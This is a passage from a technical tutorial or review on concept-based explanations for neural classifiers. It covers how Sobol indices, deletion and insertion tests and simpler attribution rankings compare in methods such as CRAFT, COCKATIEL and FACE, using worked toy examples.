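Using this ranking, Jourdan and colleagues found three dominant concepts out of 20 for each class in RoBERTa, but only one out of five in the LSTM. They conclude that the LSTM represents the task in a much more basic way. For positive reviews, RoBERTa's three dominant concepts were "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and a concept for good comedies or family films.

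This fits what one would expect of the two networks, but the rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the index squares each contribution and so makes a few concepts look more dominant than they are. If five concepts contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a score, the top three account for 80% of the contributions but 91% of the total index. A plot of the unsquared contributions might show a longer list of concepts for RoBERTa.

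The LSTM's small vocabulary is another possible explanation. Its word table has only 1,001 entries, so it probably can't tell most of the rarer words in a review apart. A network of any architecture would have little basis for finer concepts if it recognised "good" and "bad" but few of the words for plot, acting or humour. Jourdan and colleagues also trained each classifier only once. To attribute the difference to the architecture, one would have to train both networks several times, with the same vocabulary and number of concepts.

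### What the masks leave out

The masks are independent, but concepts often occur together. For example, a photograph that shows a chainsaw's blade usually shows its engine too. Independent masks therefore produce many combinations that are rare or impossible in real inputs, such as an engine at full strength with no blade. This doesn't change any concept's contribution if the head is linear, but with other heads the index partly reflects how the classifier responds to activations that rarely or never occur in practice.

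Making the masks follow the real correlations would not solve the problem, because the decomposition requires the masks to be independent. In the extreme case where two masks are always equal, fixing one also fixes the other, so both total indices are zero even if the two concepts completely determine the output.

Independent masks also understate the importance of a pattern that NMF has split in two. Suppose that r is too large and the slow-plot concept appears as two near-copies, each adding 1 to the score instead of 2. The variance of the score is now proportional to 1² + 1² + 1.5² = 4.25, so each copy has an index of 0.24 and the camerawork concept has 0.53. Camerawork moves from second place to first, although the classifier and the excerpt have not changed. Giving both copies the same mask restores the original indices of 0.64 and 0.36. One should therefore look for concepts with very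 similar directions and mask them as a group before trusting a ranking.

Masking also uses zero as the baseline, since the masks can only reduce a concept or remove it. A concept that is absent from an input therefore always gets an index of zero for that input. If the classifier labels a review negative because the review contains no praise, the ranking can't show this.

CRAFT and COCKATIEL both define a more general mask that moves a coefficient u towards a chosen baseline μ instead of zero:

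uM + μ(1 − M).

They then set μ to zero, but one could also use the concept's average coefficient. For the four toy excerpts, the averages are 1 for the slow-plot concept and 0.75 for the camerawork concept. The excerpt that does both has a coefficient of 1 for each. Its slow-plot coefficient equals the average, so the slow-plot index drops from 0.64 to 0, and the camerawork index rises from 0.36 to 1. With the average as the baseline, the indices explain why the score differs from that of a typical excerpt rather than that of an empty input, which may be closer to what a user wants to know about a single prediction.

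### Choosing the output

The ranking also depends on which output Y stands for. The class score is the simplest choice, but it ignores the other classes. A concept that adds 3 to the scores of both "negative" and "positive" would get a high index for each, even though it doesn't affect the decision.

The class probability takes the other scores into account. However, it barely changes once the classifier is confident. Suppose that the score in the toy example is 10 points higher for every mask, and that the head converts it into a probability by the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−Y)). The indices for the score stay at 0.64 and 0.36. The probability always lies between 99.98% and 99.9994%, so neither concept makes any practical difference to it. But the index divides by the variance, however small it is, and the total indices for the probability come to 0.67 and 0.43. They now sum to more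 than 1 because the curve of the logistic function creates an interaction. It is therefore a good idea to report the variance of Y next to the indices. (The LSTM that Jourdan and colleagues describe ends with the conversion to probabilities, so anyone who wants its scores has to stop one step earlier.)

In her thesis, Jourdan uses the gap between the two highest class scores as the output for a related method, TaCo, which removes information about gender from a classifier's activations. TaCo extracts one set of concepts for all classes, so it needs an output that isn't tied to any one class. But this gap can stay the same when the decision changes. For example, if removing a concept turns a lead of 1 for "surgeon" into a lead of 1 for "physician", the gap is 1 both before and after. Using the gap between two fixed classes would avoid this.

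TaCo also shows how much a concept's importance depends on what the head predicts. Jourdan used SVD to split the activations of a RoBERTa model, trained to recognise occupations from short biographies, into 20 concepts. She then ranked the concepts twice, using one head that predicts the person's occupation and another that predicts their gender. One concept, which responds to words such as "she" and "his", had an importance of 32% for gender but only 5% for occupation. Another, which responds to biographies of professors, had 12% for gender and 33% for occupation. A user would learn only from the gender ranking that the network has stored the gendered words.

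Roberts and colleagues apply the indices to a classifier's uncertainty instead of its predictions. They measure how uncertain the classifier is about each input, divide the inputs into a certain and an uncertain group, and run NMF on each group separately. Y is the estimated probability that an input belongs to the uncertain group, so a high index means the concept strongly affects whether the classifier is uncertain. In one example, a network labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The concepts behind the prediction were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs.

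They also tested whether the indices help filter out blurred or noisy images, which are no use for further training. For each image, they added up the indices of the concepts that represent noise, and they removed the images with the highest sums first. Averaged over six kinds of noise, this method scored 86.1 out of 100, compared with about 80 for removing the most uncertain images. But adding up the concept coefficients, without sensitivity analysis, scored 88.4.

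Roberts and colleagues suspect that the indices did worse because masking a concept hardly changes the output when the classifier is already very uncertain. This is plausible, since the output levels off near 1 and the index then divides one tiny variance by another. The task also favours the coefficients, because it involves detecting noise in an image, which they measure directly, rather than measuring the noise's effect on the classifier. The result is a good reason to use coefficients for finding a concept, but it is little evidence about which method better ranks concepts by their effect.

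They measure uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, which may cause another problem. If each run of the head switches off different parts, Y varies even when the mask stays the same, and the Jansen estimator adds this variation to the total index of every concept. Unimportant concepts then look more important than they are. Switching off the same parts for every mask would prevent this.

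## Testing faithfulness by removing and adding concepts

A concept with a high Sobol index should affect the classifier's output, and the most direct way to check is to remove the concept. Jourdan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if whatever it names plays a causal role in the model's behaviour. Taken literally, this definition is easy to satisfy, because removing almost any direction from the activations changes the class score a little. An explanation could also satisfy it by naming one minor cause and omitting all the major ones. The usual tests are stricter and check whether the top-ranked concepts account for most of the output.

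### Deletion and insertion

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, who in 2018 removed and added pixels in the order given by a heatmap. For concepts, deletion works like this:

1. Rank the concepts by importance, usually with one ranking for the whole class.
2. Rebuild an input's activations from all its concepts, run the head and record the class score.
3. Set the coefficient of the most important concept to zero, rebuild the activations and record the new score.
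4. Set the next coefficient to zero as well, and continue until none are left.
5. Average the scores over many inputs, plot them against the number of concepts removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

Insertion sets every coefficient to zero, then restores them one at a time, again starting with the most important. (In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues write that insertion follows an increasing order of importance, but this must be a slip, because a good ranking would then score poorly.) If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly, so the area under it is small, and the insertion curve rises quickly, so the area under it is large.

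Take the toy excerpt that complains about the plot and praises the camerawork. The slow-plot concept adds 2 to the score for "negative" and the camerawork concept takes away 1.5. Suppose a third concept adds 0.5, so that the total is 1.0. The Sobol indices are then 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. This table compares four ways of removing the concepts, with the area calculated by joining the points with straight lines:

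| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Sobol index: +2, −1.5, +0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed: +0.5, −1.5, +2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Average of all six orders | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.5 |
| From most positive to most negative: +2, +0.5, −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.0 |

In the first row, the score rises from −1.0 to 0.5 at the second step because that step removes the camerawork concept, which was lowering the score. The Sobol index ignores the sign of a contribution, so a curve in Sobol order can go up as well as down. The order in the last row does better, and Fel and colleagues prove that it is optimal when the head is linear.

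The Sobol order beats the random average by 1.5, and the reversed order does worse than the average by the same amount. These two differences are always equal with a linear head, because removing a concept changes the score by a fixed amount no matter when it is removed. Inserting the concepts in Sobol order gives scores of 0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, each equal to 1.0 minus the deletion score at the same step. For class scores from a linear head, insertion and the reversed order therefore add no information to the deletion result.

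### COCKATIEL and CRAFT: testing the ranking

Jourdan and colleagues ran both tests on their RoBERTa classifier for film reviews. They drew ten sets of 10,000 reviews and compared the Sobol order with a random order and the reversed Sobol order. On both tests the Sobol order did better than the random order and much better than the reversed one. They plot the curves with standard deviations but do not report the areas under them, so it is hard to say how much better the Sobol order did. IMDB has only 50,000 reviews, so the ten sets overlap and probably vary less than independent sets would.

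The two tests and two comparisons give weaker support than they appear to. Only a linear map follows the factorised layer, so all the curves reflect one result, that the Sobol order beats a random one. That result was also fairly predictable. With a linear head, the index ranks concepts by the size of their contributions, and removing the largest first lowers the score quickly as long as most of them are positive. They usually will be, because the reviews come from the class that the classifier predicted. The test would still catch a programming error, such as computing the indices for the wrong class.

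In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues also compared the Sobol order with the order given by TCAV scores, which is a harder comparison. They used ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50, and 100,000 ImageNet images for each of five random seeds. The Sobol order gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion, both with NMF and with three other factorisation methods, including PCA and ICA.

This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores do, although TCAV may have been at a disadvantage. If the network was cut at the last hidden layer, the derivative used to compute the TCAV score is the same for every image. It then doesn't depend on how strongly a concept is present, and the score, which is the share of images with a positive derivative, can only be 0 or 1.

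Different concepts can produce similar curves, just as they can produce similar reconstruction errors. The small variation between runs is therefore not enough to show that the concepts are stable, although Fel and colleagues also take it as a sign that they are.

### FACE: comparing sets of concepts

The tests in *FACE* compare methods of finding concepts. The researchers ranked the concepts with Sobol indices and recorded the classifier's accuracy instead of the class score. Their deletion score also runs in the opposite direction. It measures the area over the curve, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in the work on COCKATIEL and CRAFT. With r concepts, the formula is

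deletion score = (1/(r + 1)) Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracyₖ),

where k runs from 1 to r, accuracyₖ is the accuracy after removing the top k concepts, and accuracy₀ is the accuracy on the full reconstruction. The insertion score is the ordinary area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better there too. These are the averages over five runs for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts:

| Images | Deletion, ICE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE | Insertion, ICE | Insertion, CRAFT | Insertion, FACE |
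|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| COCO | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

If accuracy stayed at 100% and then dropped to zero in one step, an ImageNet score of 0.891 would correspond to a drop at about the third removal, 0.752 at about the sixth, and 0.484 at about the thirteenth. The differences between these scores are much larger than the variation between runs. On CelebA, the gap between FACE and CRAFT is about as large as that variation.

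FACE clearly scores best on this measure, but the measure favours any method that packs most of the activations into a few concepts. In the extreme case, the first concept for "train" could be the average activation of all train pictures, with almost nothing left for the other 24. Removing it would ruin every prediction at once, giving the maximum deletion score of 25/26, or 0.96. Insertion would go just as well, because the average alone is enough to get the class right, but the explanation would show only that the picture looks like a typical train.

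Concentrating importance in a few concepts seems to affect the deletion score. The FACE paper reports a Gini index, which is 0 if all concepts are equally important and close to 1 if a single concept has all the importance. On ImageNet it is 0.54 for ICE, 0.84 for CRAFT and 0.90 for FACE, and the deletion scores put the three methods in the same order. The paper reasonably counts a high Gini index as an advantage, since a short list of concepts is easier to understand, but this concentration makes the deletion score a poor measure of faithfulness on its own.

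The starting values matter even more than the choice of method. For the class "golf", switching from SVD to random starting values lowered FACE's deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39 and the Gini index from 0.95 to 0.68. One possible reason is that the first direction of an SVD on non-negative data is usually close to the average activation.

A method can get a high deletion score without closely matching the original predictions. When FACE used a penalty on the class scores instead of the KL divergence, its deletion score was still 0.824, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT, even though its KL divergence was worse than CRAFT's.

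Two other features of the score make comparisons difficult:

- **The starting accuracy limits the score.** CRAFT's reconstructions for "train" in COCO begin at 40% accuracy, so its deletion score for that class cannot exceed 0.38, however good the ranking is. Dividing by the starting accuracy would remove this effect.
- **The number of classes matters.** Once all the concepts are gone, the head gives the same answer for every input. With the four CelebA classes, that answer is correct for one class. This could explain part of the low deletion scores on CelebA, which FACE's developers attribute to simpler decisions that rely on fewer features.

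### Choosing the controls

Comparison with a random order tests only the ranking, because the concepts stay the same. In the CRAFT experiment, for example, the Sobol order also performed best when applied to PCA's concepts, which Fel and colleagues consider less interpretable than NMF's. So the steep curves are not evidence that NMF's concepts are better than others.

A random order is easy to beat, even when testing only the ranking. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter control for classifiers trained to predict through concepts. It compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number at random from those that contribute positively. In the worked example, removing the top concept brings the score to −1.0. Removing one of the three concepts at random brings it to 0.67 on average, but choosing only between the two positive ones brings it to −0.25.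 The top concept's lead over random removal shrinks from 1.67 to 0.75 because it no longer includes the advantage of removing a positive concept rather than a negative one.

Testing the concepts themselves requires other concepts for comparison:

| Control | How to run it | What a clear lead would support |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Use r randomly chosen rows of A as the concepts, fit their coefficients by non-negative least squares and rank them in the same way | The factorisation found better directions than chance |
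| Single neurons | Treat each activation as a concept | Grouping the neurons was worthwhile |
| Random weights | Repeat everything on an untrained copy of the network | The result depends on what the network has learned |

Removing one of 20 concepts changes far more than removing one of 768 neurons, so the horizontal axis should show the share of the activations' squared norm that has been removed, not the number of items. This also reduces the advantage of a method that puts nearly everything into one concept. For random directions, one should also report the reconstruction error, because if a set of directions reconstructs the activations poorly, the predictions differ from the classifier's original ones before any direction is removed.

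Kumar and Ahuja similarly propose that every measure of faithfulness should give a worse score as one replaces more of an explanation with random concepts. The earlier measures they tested failed this test. Kumar and Ahuja left out deletion because they consider it unreliable, so their experiment doesn't show whether deletion would pass.

The control with random weights comes from research on heatmaps. Some methods produce similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one, and both can look plausible. Fel and colleagues ran this check on a ResNet50V2 in the supplement to *CRAFT*. With random weights, the three most important concepts for "chain saw" mostly reflected colour and included none of the blades and engines found in the trained network. They conclude that CRAFT passes the check.

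This comparison of pictures shows that the concepts depend on training, at least for the one class presented. It doesn't show that the deletion results do, because it didn't include deletion curves. An untrained head also turns activations into scores, and Sobol indices would identify the concepts that move those scores most. The deletion curve could therefore be steep even if the network has learned nothing. Running the deletion test on both the trained and untrained networks would show how much of the steepness comes from training.

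### Activations the head has never met

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to deletion. The first is that setting a concept's coefficient to zero may disturb other concepts or fail to remove the concept completely, for example if NMF has split it in two.

Their second objection is that the altered activations may be unlike any that a real input produces, and a complicated model can behave unpredictably on such activations. Researchers working on heatmaps have built models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which conceals the models' reliance on an undesirable feature. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) says that deletion in general has this problem, because a drop in the output can reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the importance of what was removed.

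This matters little for class scores from a linear head, such as those in COCKATIEL's test, but it matters more when the network is cut at an earlier layer. The same is true of the random masks used to compute the Sobol indices. Removing the slow-plot concept from the toy excerpt (2, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1, 3), the same vector as the excerpt that only praises the camerawork. Removing both concepts leaves (0, 0, 0), which matches none of the excerpts, but a linear head treats both cases the same way.

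Accuracy is less robust than the class score, even with a linear head. When most of the activations have been removed, the scores of all thousand ImageNet classes have shifted, and any class may have the highest score. FACE's deletion score counts a change in the predicted class as a success, whichever class replaces the original. The area under the deletion curve also gives late steps, when few concepts are left, as much weight as early ones.

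Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the distance from reconstructed activations to the nearest real ones, but with every concept present, so their results don't show whether activations stay close to real ones after concepts are removed. An evaluator could easily repeat the measurement after each removal and mark the point on the curve where the distance first exceeds the largest distance for held-out inputs. The curve is less reliable beyond that point.

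ROAR, a method from work on heatmaps, retrains the model on inputs with the important parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. For concepts this would take little compute, because only the small head needs retraining. But it doesn't test which concepts the original classifier relied on. If two concepts carry the same information, a retrained head can use the second when the first is removed, with little loss of accuracy. The first concept then looks unimportant even if the original classifier relied on it entirely.

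The test also leaves out whatever the factorisation missed, because the deletion curve starts from the score of the reconstruction. Marking the original score on the plot shows any gap between the two scores.

Finally, deletion removes a concept using the same direction that defines it. The video paper objects that methods like CRAFT intervene inside the model they explain, and proposes regenerating the input instead. For a film review, one could rewrite the text without the complaint about the slow plot, run the whole classifier again and compare the change in score with the change predicted by concept deletion. If the score falls much less than predicted, the concept probably also responds to something else in the review.

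## Choosing between Sobol indices and simpler rankings

The deletion tests on COCKATIEL and CRAFT compared the Sobol order only with a random order, its own reverse and TCAV scores. Several rankings that take far less computation are stronger baselines, and some are provably better than the Sobol order on those tests when the concepts are extracted after the last hidden layer. Which ranking to use depends mostly on whether the head is linear.

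### The Sobol index of a linear head

In most classifiers, including the RoBERTa models that Jourdan and colleagues modified for COCKATIEL, only a linear map follows the last hidden layer. This is why Zhang and colleagues chose that layer for ICE. At earlier layers they could only average each concept's weight over many inputs.

Let w be the head's weights for one class and b its bias, and let Wⱼ be column j of W. One unit of concept j changes the class score by gⱼ = w·Wⱼ, so the concept contributes kⱼ = uⱼgⱼ to the score of an input with coefficient uⱼ. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues work out what seven other rankings reduce to in this case, but not the Sobol index. Its squared-contribution formula follows from the score under masks M, which is Y = b + Σ Mⱼkⱼ. If the masks are independent and each has variance v, then V(Y) = v Σ kⱼ². Freezing every mask except Mᵢ leaves a variance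 of vkᵢ², whatever values the other masks have, so Tᵢ = kᵢ²/Σ kⱼ². Because v cancels, masks that are always 0 or 1 would give the same index.

For a single input, the Sobol order is therefore the same as the order of the contributions by absolute value. In the example with contributions of +2, −1.5 and +0.5, a reader who saw only a bar chart of the indices would probably mistake the second concept, praise for the camerawork, for a reason behind the negative verdict.

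With NMF, adding a plus or minus sign to each Sobol index is enough to indicate whether the concept raises or lowers the class score, which the index alone doesn't show. The coefficients are never negative, so kⱼ always has the same sign as gⱼ, and each concept affects the score in the same direction wherever it occurs. PCA and ICA allow negative coefficients, so the sign can change from one input to the next.

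### What the simpler rankings compute

These are the results for a linear head, with zero as the baseline:

| Ranking | A concept's score | With a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to the coefficient | gⱼ |
| SmoothGrad | Average of this derivative over slightly noisy copies of the coefficients | gⱼ |
| VarGrad | Variance of the derivative over the same copies | 0 |
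| Gradient Input | Derivative times coefficient | kⱼ |
| Integrated Gradients | Coefficient times the average derivative on the way from zero to the input | kⱼ |
| Occlusion | Drop in the class score when one removes the concept | kⱼ |
| RISE | Average class score under random masks that leave the concept intact | kⱼ/2 plus a constant |
| Total Sobol index | Share of the variance that involves the concept | kⱼ²/Σ k² |

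(Fel and colleagues give half of kⱼ for Integrated Gradients, which seems to be a slip in the integral. The order stays the same.)

The plain gradient is a poor way to rank concepts for a single input because it doesn't measure whether a concept is present. For the toy excerpt whose only complaint is about the plot, the camerawork concept has a gradient of −1.5, although the excerpt doesn't mention the camerawork. The gradient also depends on the arbitrary size of the concepts. Halving the slow-plot concept lowers its gradient from 2 to 1, but its contribution stays the same because its coefficients double.

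TCAV discards even more information because it uses only the sign of the derivative, although Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use its size. With a linear head, 25 concepts therefore fall into two groups, and their order within each group is arbitrary. Beating TCAV at this layer is weak evidence of how Sobol indices compare with Gradient Input.

### Why the signed order is optimal

Fel and colleagues prove that, at the last hidden layer, Gradient Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE give the best possible results for deletion and insertion. Their proof relies on the condition that a concept with a larger contribution never gets a lower importance score. The Sobol index can violate this condition. For example, it gives a contribution of −1.5 a higher score than one of +0.5.

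The proof uses matroids, structures in which a greedy algorithm (one that always takes the best remaining item) finds the best set of every size. With a linear head, removing a set of concepts lowers the class score by the sum of their contributions. The best set of n concepts therefore consists of the n largest contributions and always contains the best set of n − 1, so one order can be optimal at every step.

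In the example, removing the concept that contributes +2 lowers the class score most, and the best pair to remove is the concepts that contribute +2 and +0.5. Removing that pair leaves a class score of −1.5, while removing the first two concepts in the Sobol order leaves 0.5.

The condition as stated is slightly too weak. VarGrad satisfies it by giving every concept a score of zero, but tied concepts can be placed in any order. The condition should require a strictly higher score for a strictly larger contribution. The four rankings in the theorem also meet this stricter version.

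A second theorem concerns μFidelity, which depends on the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order. It is the correlation, over many random sets of m concepts, between the sum of a set's importance scores and the drop in the class score when that set is removed. With a linear head, the drop is the sum of the removed concepts' contributions. The correlation is therefore 1 if the importance scores equal the contributions up to a positive factor and an added constant, as it is for the same four rankings.

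For the three concepts in the example, the Sobol indices have a correlation of only 0.39, whether one removes concepts singly or in pairs. If the camerawork concept added 1.5 instead of subtracting it, the correlation would be 0.99. The low correlation here is nearly all due to losing the sign, and very little of it is due to squaring.

The theorems are weaker evidence that the explanations are good. Occlusion measures the same thing as the first step of a deletion test, and with a linear head the later steps add nothing. These rankings therefore score best by construction, even if nobody can understand the concepts. The lowest deletion curve is also not always what a user wants. The signed order puts the concept that lowers the score most in last place, behind concepts that contribute nothing. Sorting by absolute contribution and showing the sign is better for seeing everything that moved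 the score.

The theorems also apply only to the class score, though they extend easily to probabilities when there are two classes. The probability of "negative" depends only on the difference between the two class scores and rises with it, so ranking concepts by their contributions to this difference gives the lowest probability at every step. With a thousand classes, there may be no single order that is best at every step.

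### When Sobol indices are worth the extra work

The case for Sobol indices is stronger when the chosen layer is further from the output. Fel and colleagues argue in *CRAFT* that gradients in large networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. This matters when CRAFT splits a concept at an earlier layer. The argument does not apply at the last hidden layer, because the rest of the network is a linear map, whose gradient is constant.

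A non-linear head can also mislead the simplest rankings, even without noise. Suppose that either of two concepts is enough for the full output, so that Y = min(1, M₁ + M₂), and that both are fully present. Removing one doesn't change the output, so Occlusion gives each concept zero. Gradient Input also gives each zero, because the output has levelled off and its derivative is zero. The total Sobol index is 0.6 for each concept, which correctly shows that both matter. The first-order index is 0.4 for each, and the difference between the indices shows that the concepts interact.

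Integrated Gradients also handles this case. Between zero and the input, the output rises during the first half and then stays flat, so each concept gets 0.5. The method also keeps the sign of each concept's contribution. Fel and colleagues use 30 steps, so each input needs 30 derivative calculations regardless of the number of concepts, while Sobol indices need hundreds of runs of the head. After proving their theorems, they switched to Integrated Gradients for the rest of their 2023 comparison. Sobol indices remain useful for detecting interactions and for heads that provide no derivatives.

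Sobol indices are also worth considering when explaining probabilities. *FACE* notes that the conversion from class scores to probabilities is nonlinear even when the classifier head is linear.

### How later work has chosen

Later papers differ in which method they use. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues chose Gradient Input because it is simple and efficient, and they cite the optimality result. That result may not cover all their classifiers. They split DistilBERT at its [CLS] token, and the standard DistilBERT classifier has a hidden layer between that token and the class scores. If they kept this layer in the head after the split, Gradient Input is only an approximation for that classifier.

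FACE keeps the Sobol indices because they did better than TCAV in CRAFT's experiments. That comparison did not include Gradient Input, so it gives no reason to prefer Sobol indices over Gradient Input. Using Sobol indices also raises FACE's Gini index, because they square the contributions. For example, contributions of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini index of 0.27, while the corresponding Sobol indices have a Gini index of 0.44.

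### One input or a whole class

A contribution describes one input, so the natural summary for a whole class is the mean contribution. The greedy argument still applies, because removing a set of concepts lowers the average class score by the sum of their mean contributions. Sorting by the mean therefore gives the lowest average deletion curve that a single order for the whole class can achieve. With NMF, the contributions of one concept all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel out across inputs.

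Poché and colleagues use the maximum instead: a concept's importance for a class is its highest contribution to any input that the classifier assigns to that class. This picks up rare but decisive concepts, but a single unusual input can determine the result, and concepts that lower the score tend to vanish. The head classifies three of the four toy excerpts as negative:

| Concept | Contributions to the three excerpts | Mean | Maximum |
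|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plot | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Camerawork | 0, −1.5, −1.5 | −1.00 | 0 |

By the maximum, the camerawork concept has no importance, although it lowers the score of two excerpts out of three.

Fel and colleagues divide a concept's importance for a class into two quantities. **Prevalence** is based on how often the concept is the most important one for an input. **Reliability** is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs where that concept ranks first. Both require a ranking of concepts for each input, preferably by signed scores, because without signs the top concept could be one that counts against the class.

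For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of the images, while a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. A ranking for the whole class would put the peel first and might hide the pile, yet the pile is the better place to look for mistakes. The 40% probably comes from few images, because all concepts other than the peel were on top in only the remaining 10%. The low reliability also doesn't prove that the pile caused the errors, since those images may be difficult for other reasons. Prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that comes a close second in every image has a prevalence of zero.

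Fel and colleagues also use the full list of importance scores for each image. They map the images so that those with similar scores lie close together. Neighbouring images may look quite different, but the classifier recognised them by similar concepts. For "espresso", the map separates images recognised by the foam, the latte art, the cup's handle, a transparent cup, or, most often, the coffee itself. Averaging the scores over the class would merge these five groups. FACE explains only whole classes, which its developers list as a limitation.

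### Which ranking to use

| Case | Suitable ranking |
|---|---|
| Linear head, one input | Contributions kⱼ, sorted by size and shown with their signs |
| Linear head, whole class | Mean contributions, with prevalence and reliability to find subgroups and mistakes |
| Choice between two particular classes | Contributions to the difference between their scores |
| Non-linear head or earlier layer | Integrated Gradients for the direction of each effect, and first-order and total Sobol indices for interactions |
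| Probability as the output | Integrated Gradients or Sobol indices, together with the variance of the output |
| Head without access to derivatives | Sobol indices or RISE, with Occlusion as a quick first check |
| Comparison with published CRAFT or COCKATIEL results | Total Sobol indices, with a sign added for each concept |

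## Finding the words or image regions behind a concept, and naming it

A ranking might show that concept 7 matters most for negative film reviews, but the factorisation represents it only as a column of several hundred numbers. To find out what the concept responds to, one must examine the inputs.

### Reading the excerpts with the highest coefficients

The quickest method is to sort the excerpts by their coefficient for the concept and read the top of the list. COCKATIEL and CRAFT both treat the top 10% as containing the concept. That is 1,000 out of 10,000 excerpts, so people usually look at far fewer. Fel and colleagues' Xplique version of CRAFT shows ten crops per concept by default.

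The ten excerpts with the highest coefficients are extreme cases and may look more alike than the rest. For example, all ten may call a film the worst ever made, while the other 990 are only mildly negative. A random sample from the whole top 10% shows whether the same description still fits, and a few excerpts with coefficients near zero show what the concept doesn't cover.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean that an excerpt is mainly about the concept. In the toy example, the excerpt with the highest slow-plot coefficient, 2, also praises the camerawork, while the pure complaint has a coefficient of only 1. It helps to make a second list, sorted by the concept's share of the reconstruction. To calculate this share, Akash and colleagues multiply the size of each concept's coefficients by the length of its direction, then divide by the sum of these products over all concepts. The slow-plot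 concept's share is 100% for the pure complaint and 59% for the mixed excerpt, so the pure complaint comes first on the second list.

### Removing words from a text

Even a short excerpt contains several words that could explain its coefficient. To tell them apart, Jourdan and colleagues use occlusion:

1. Run the excerpt through h and compute its coefficient u for the concept.
2. Mask word or clause j, run the excerpt through h again and compute the new coefficient u₋ⱼ.
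3. Take the difference, φⱼ = u − u₋ⱼ.

A large positive φ means the concept depends on the word. A negative φ means the word lowered the coefficient, as "not" might in "not boring at all".

Each masked word takes one run of h, which gives φ for every concept at once, so a 200-word review needs 201 runs, including one on the unmasked text. Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion partly because, in earlier tests on an LSTM and BERT, it had been more faithful than several gradient methods and the Sobol method. But those tests explained the classifier's output, not concept coefficients.

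COCKATIEL's published formula fits each concept alone. Since neither the activations nor the concepts contain negative numbers, the solution is simply

u = a·Wₖ / ‖Wₖ‖²,

where Wₖ is the concept's column of W. For the excerpt with activations (2, 2, 3), the slow-plot coefficient is therefore 1.2 instead of 1, and φ changes too. Suppose that the excerpt reads "The plot drags, but the photography is beautiful", and that masking a clause removes exactly one unit of its concept:

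| Masked clause | Activations left | φ for slow plot, alone | φ for slow plot, joint | φ for camerawork, alone | φ for camerawork, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags" | (0, 1, 3) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "but the photography is beautiful" | (2, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

If we fit the slow-plot concept alone, it seems to depend partly on the praise for the photography. When both concept vectors have length one, this false dependence equals their cosine similarity.

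The class score shows that the joint values of φ are right. Masking the second clause raises the score for "negative" from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. One unit of slow plot adds 2 to the score and one unit of camerawork subtracts 1.5, so the joint values predict a change of exactly 1.5, while the separate values predict 1.1. With a linear head, joint coefficients account for the whole change except the part due to the residual.

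The separate fit can also distort COCKATIEL's coloured texts. Jourdan and colleagues give each word or clause the colour of the concept with the highest φ, and a darker shade for a higher value. But φ depends on the size of each concept, which is arbitrary. If the factorisation had returned the slow-plot concept at a tenth of its size, its φ for the photography clause would be 2 instead of 0.2, and the clause would take the slow-plot colour. Scaling all concepts to length one prevents this. The joint fit also prevents it in this example, because it gives the slow-plot concept a φ of zero for that clause, and rescaling the concept doesn't change a zero.

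The software may not follow the published formula. In Interpreto's later implementation of the method of Jourdan and colleagues, one call returns the coefficients of all concepts, which suggests a joint fit. One can check any implementation by passing in the sum of two overlapping columns of W as the activations. A joint fit returns 1 for both concepts, while separate fits return more than 1.

Printing the masked texts can also reveal mistakes in the occlusion code. When a developer proposed adding Jourdan and colleagues' method to Xplique, a reviewer found that the code dropped every word the user had not listed. If the user listed "cat" and "garden" for the sentence "My cat is in the garden", the code compared the full sentence with "garden" alone and with "cat" alone, so each φ mostly measured the loss of the other words. The reviewer also warned that joining words with spaces could lose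 punctuation and change the meaning.

The replacement for a masked word also matters. Jourdan and colleagues replace the token with a zero. If this means token number 0, they are inserting RoBERTa's start-of-text marker, which does not normally appear in the middle of a sentence. RoBERTa's own mask token would be less unusual, because it appeared throughout the model's original training.

Masking single words gives the finest detail but misses repetition. If a review calls a film "dull and boring", masking either adjective may hardly lower the coefficient because the other remains. Masking the whole clause removes both. Jourdan and colleagues recommend trying several combinations of excerpts and masks, and advise against masking clauses if the concepts come from single words.

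### Mapping a concept onto an image

Occlusion also works for images, by covering one patch at a time and recomputing the coefficients. It takes many runs of the network, though, and the patches limit the detail. Gradient methods are faster, but they need the derivative of a concept coefficient with respect to every pixel. By the chain rule,

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a · ∂a/∂x.

Standard software computes the second factor, the effect of the pixels on the activations. The first factor is harder to compute because u comes from a minimisation that keeps every coefficient non-negative, and no single formula gives the result.

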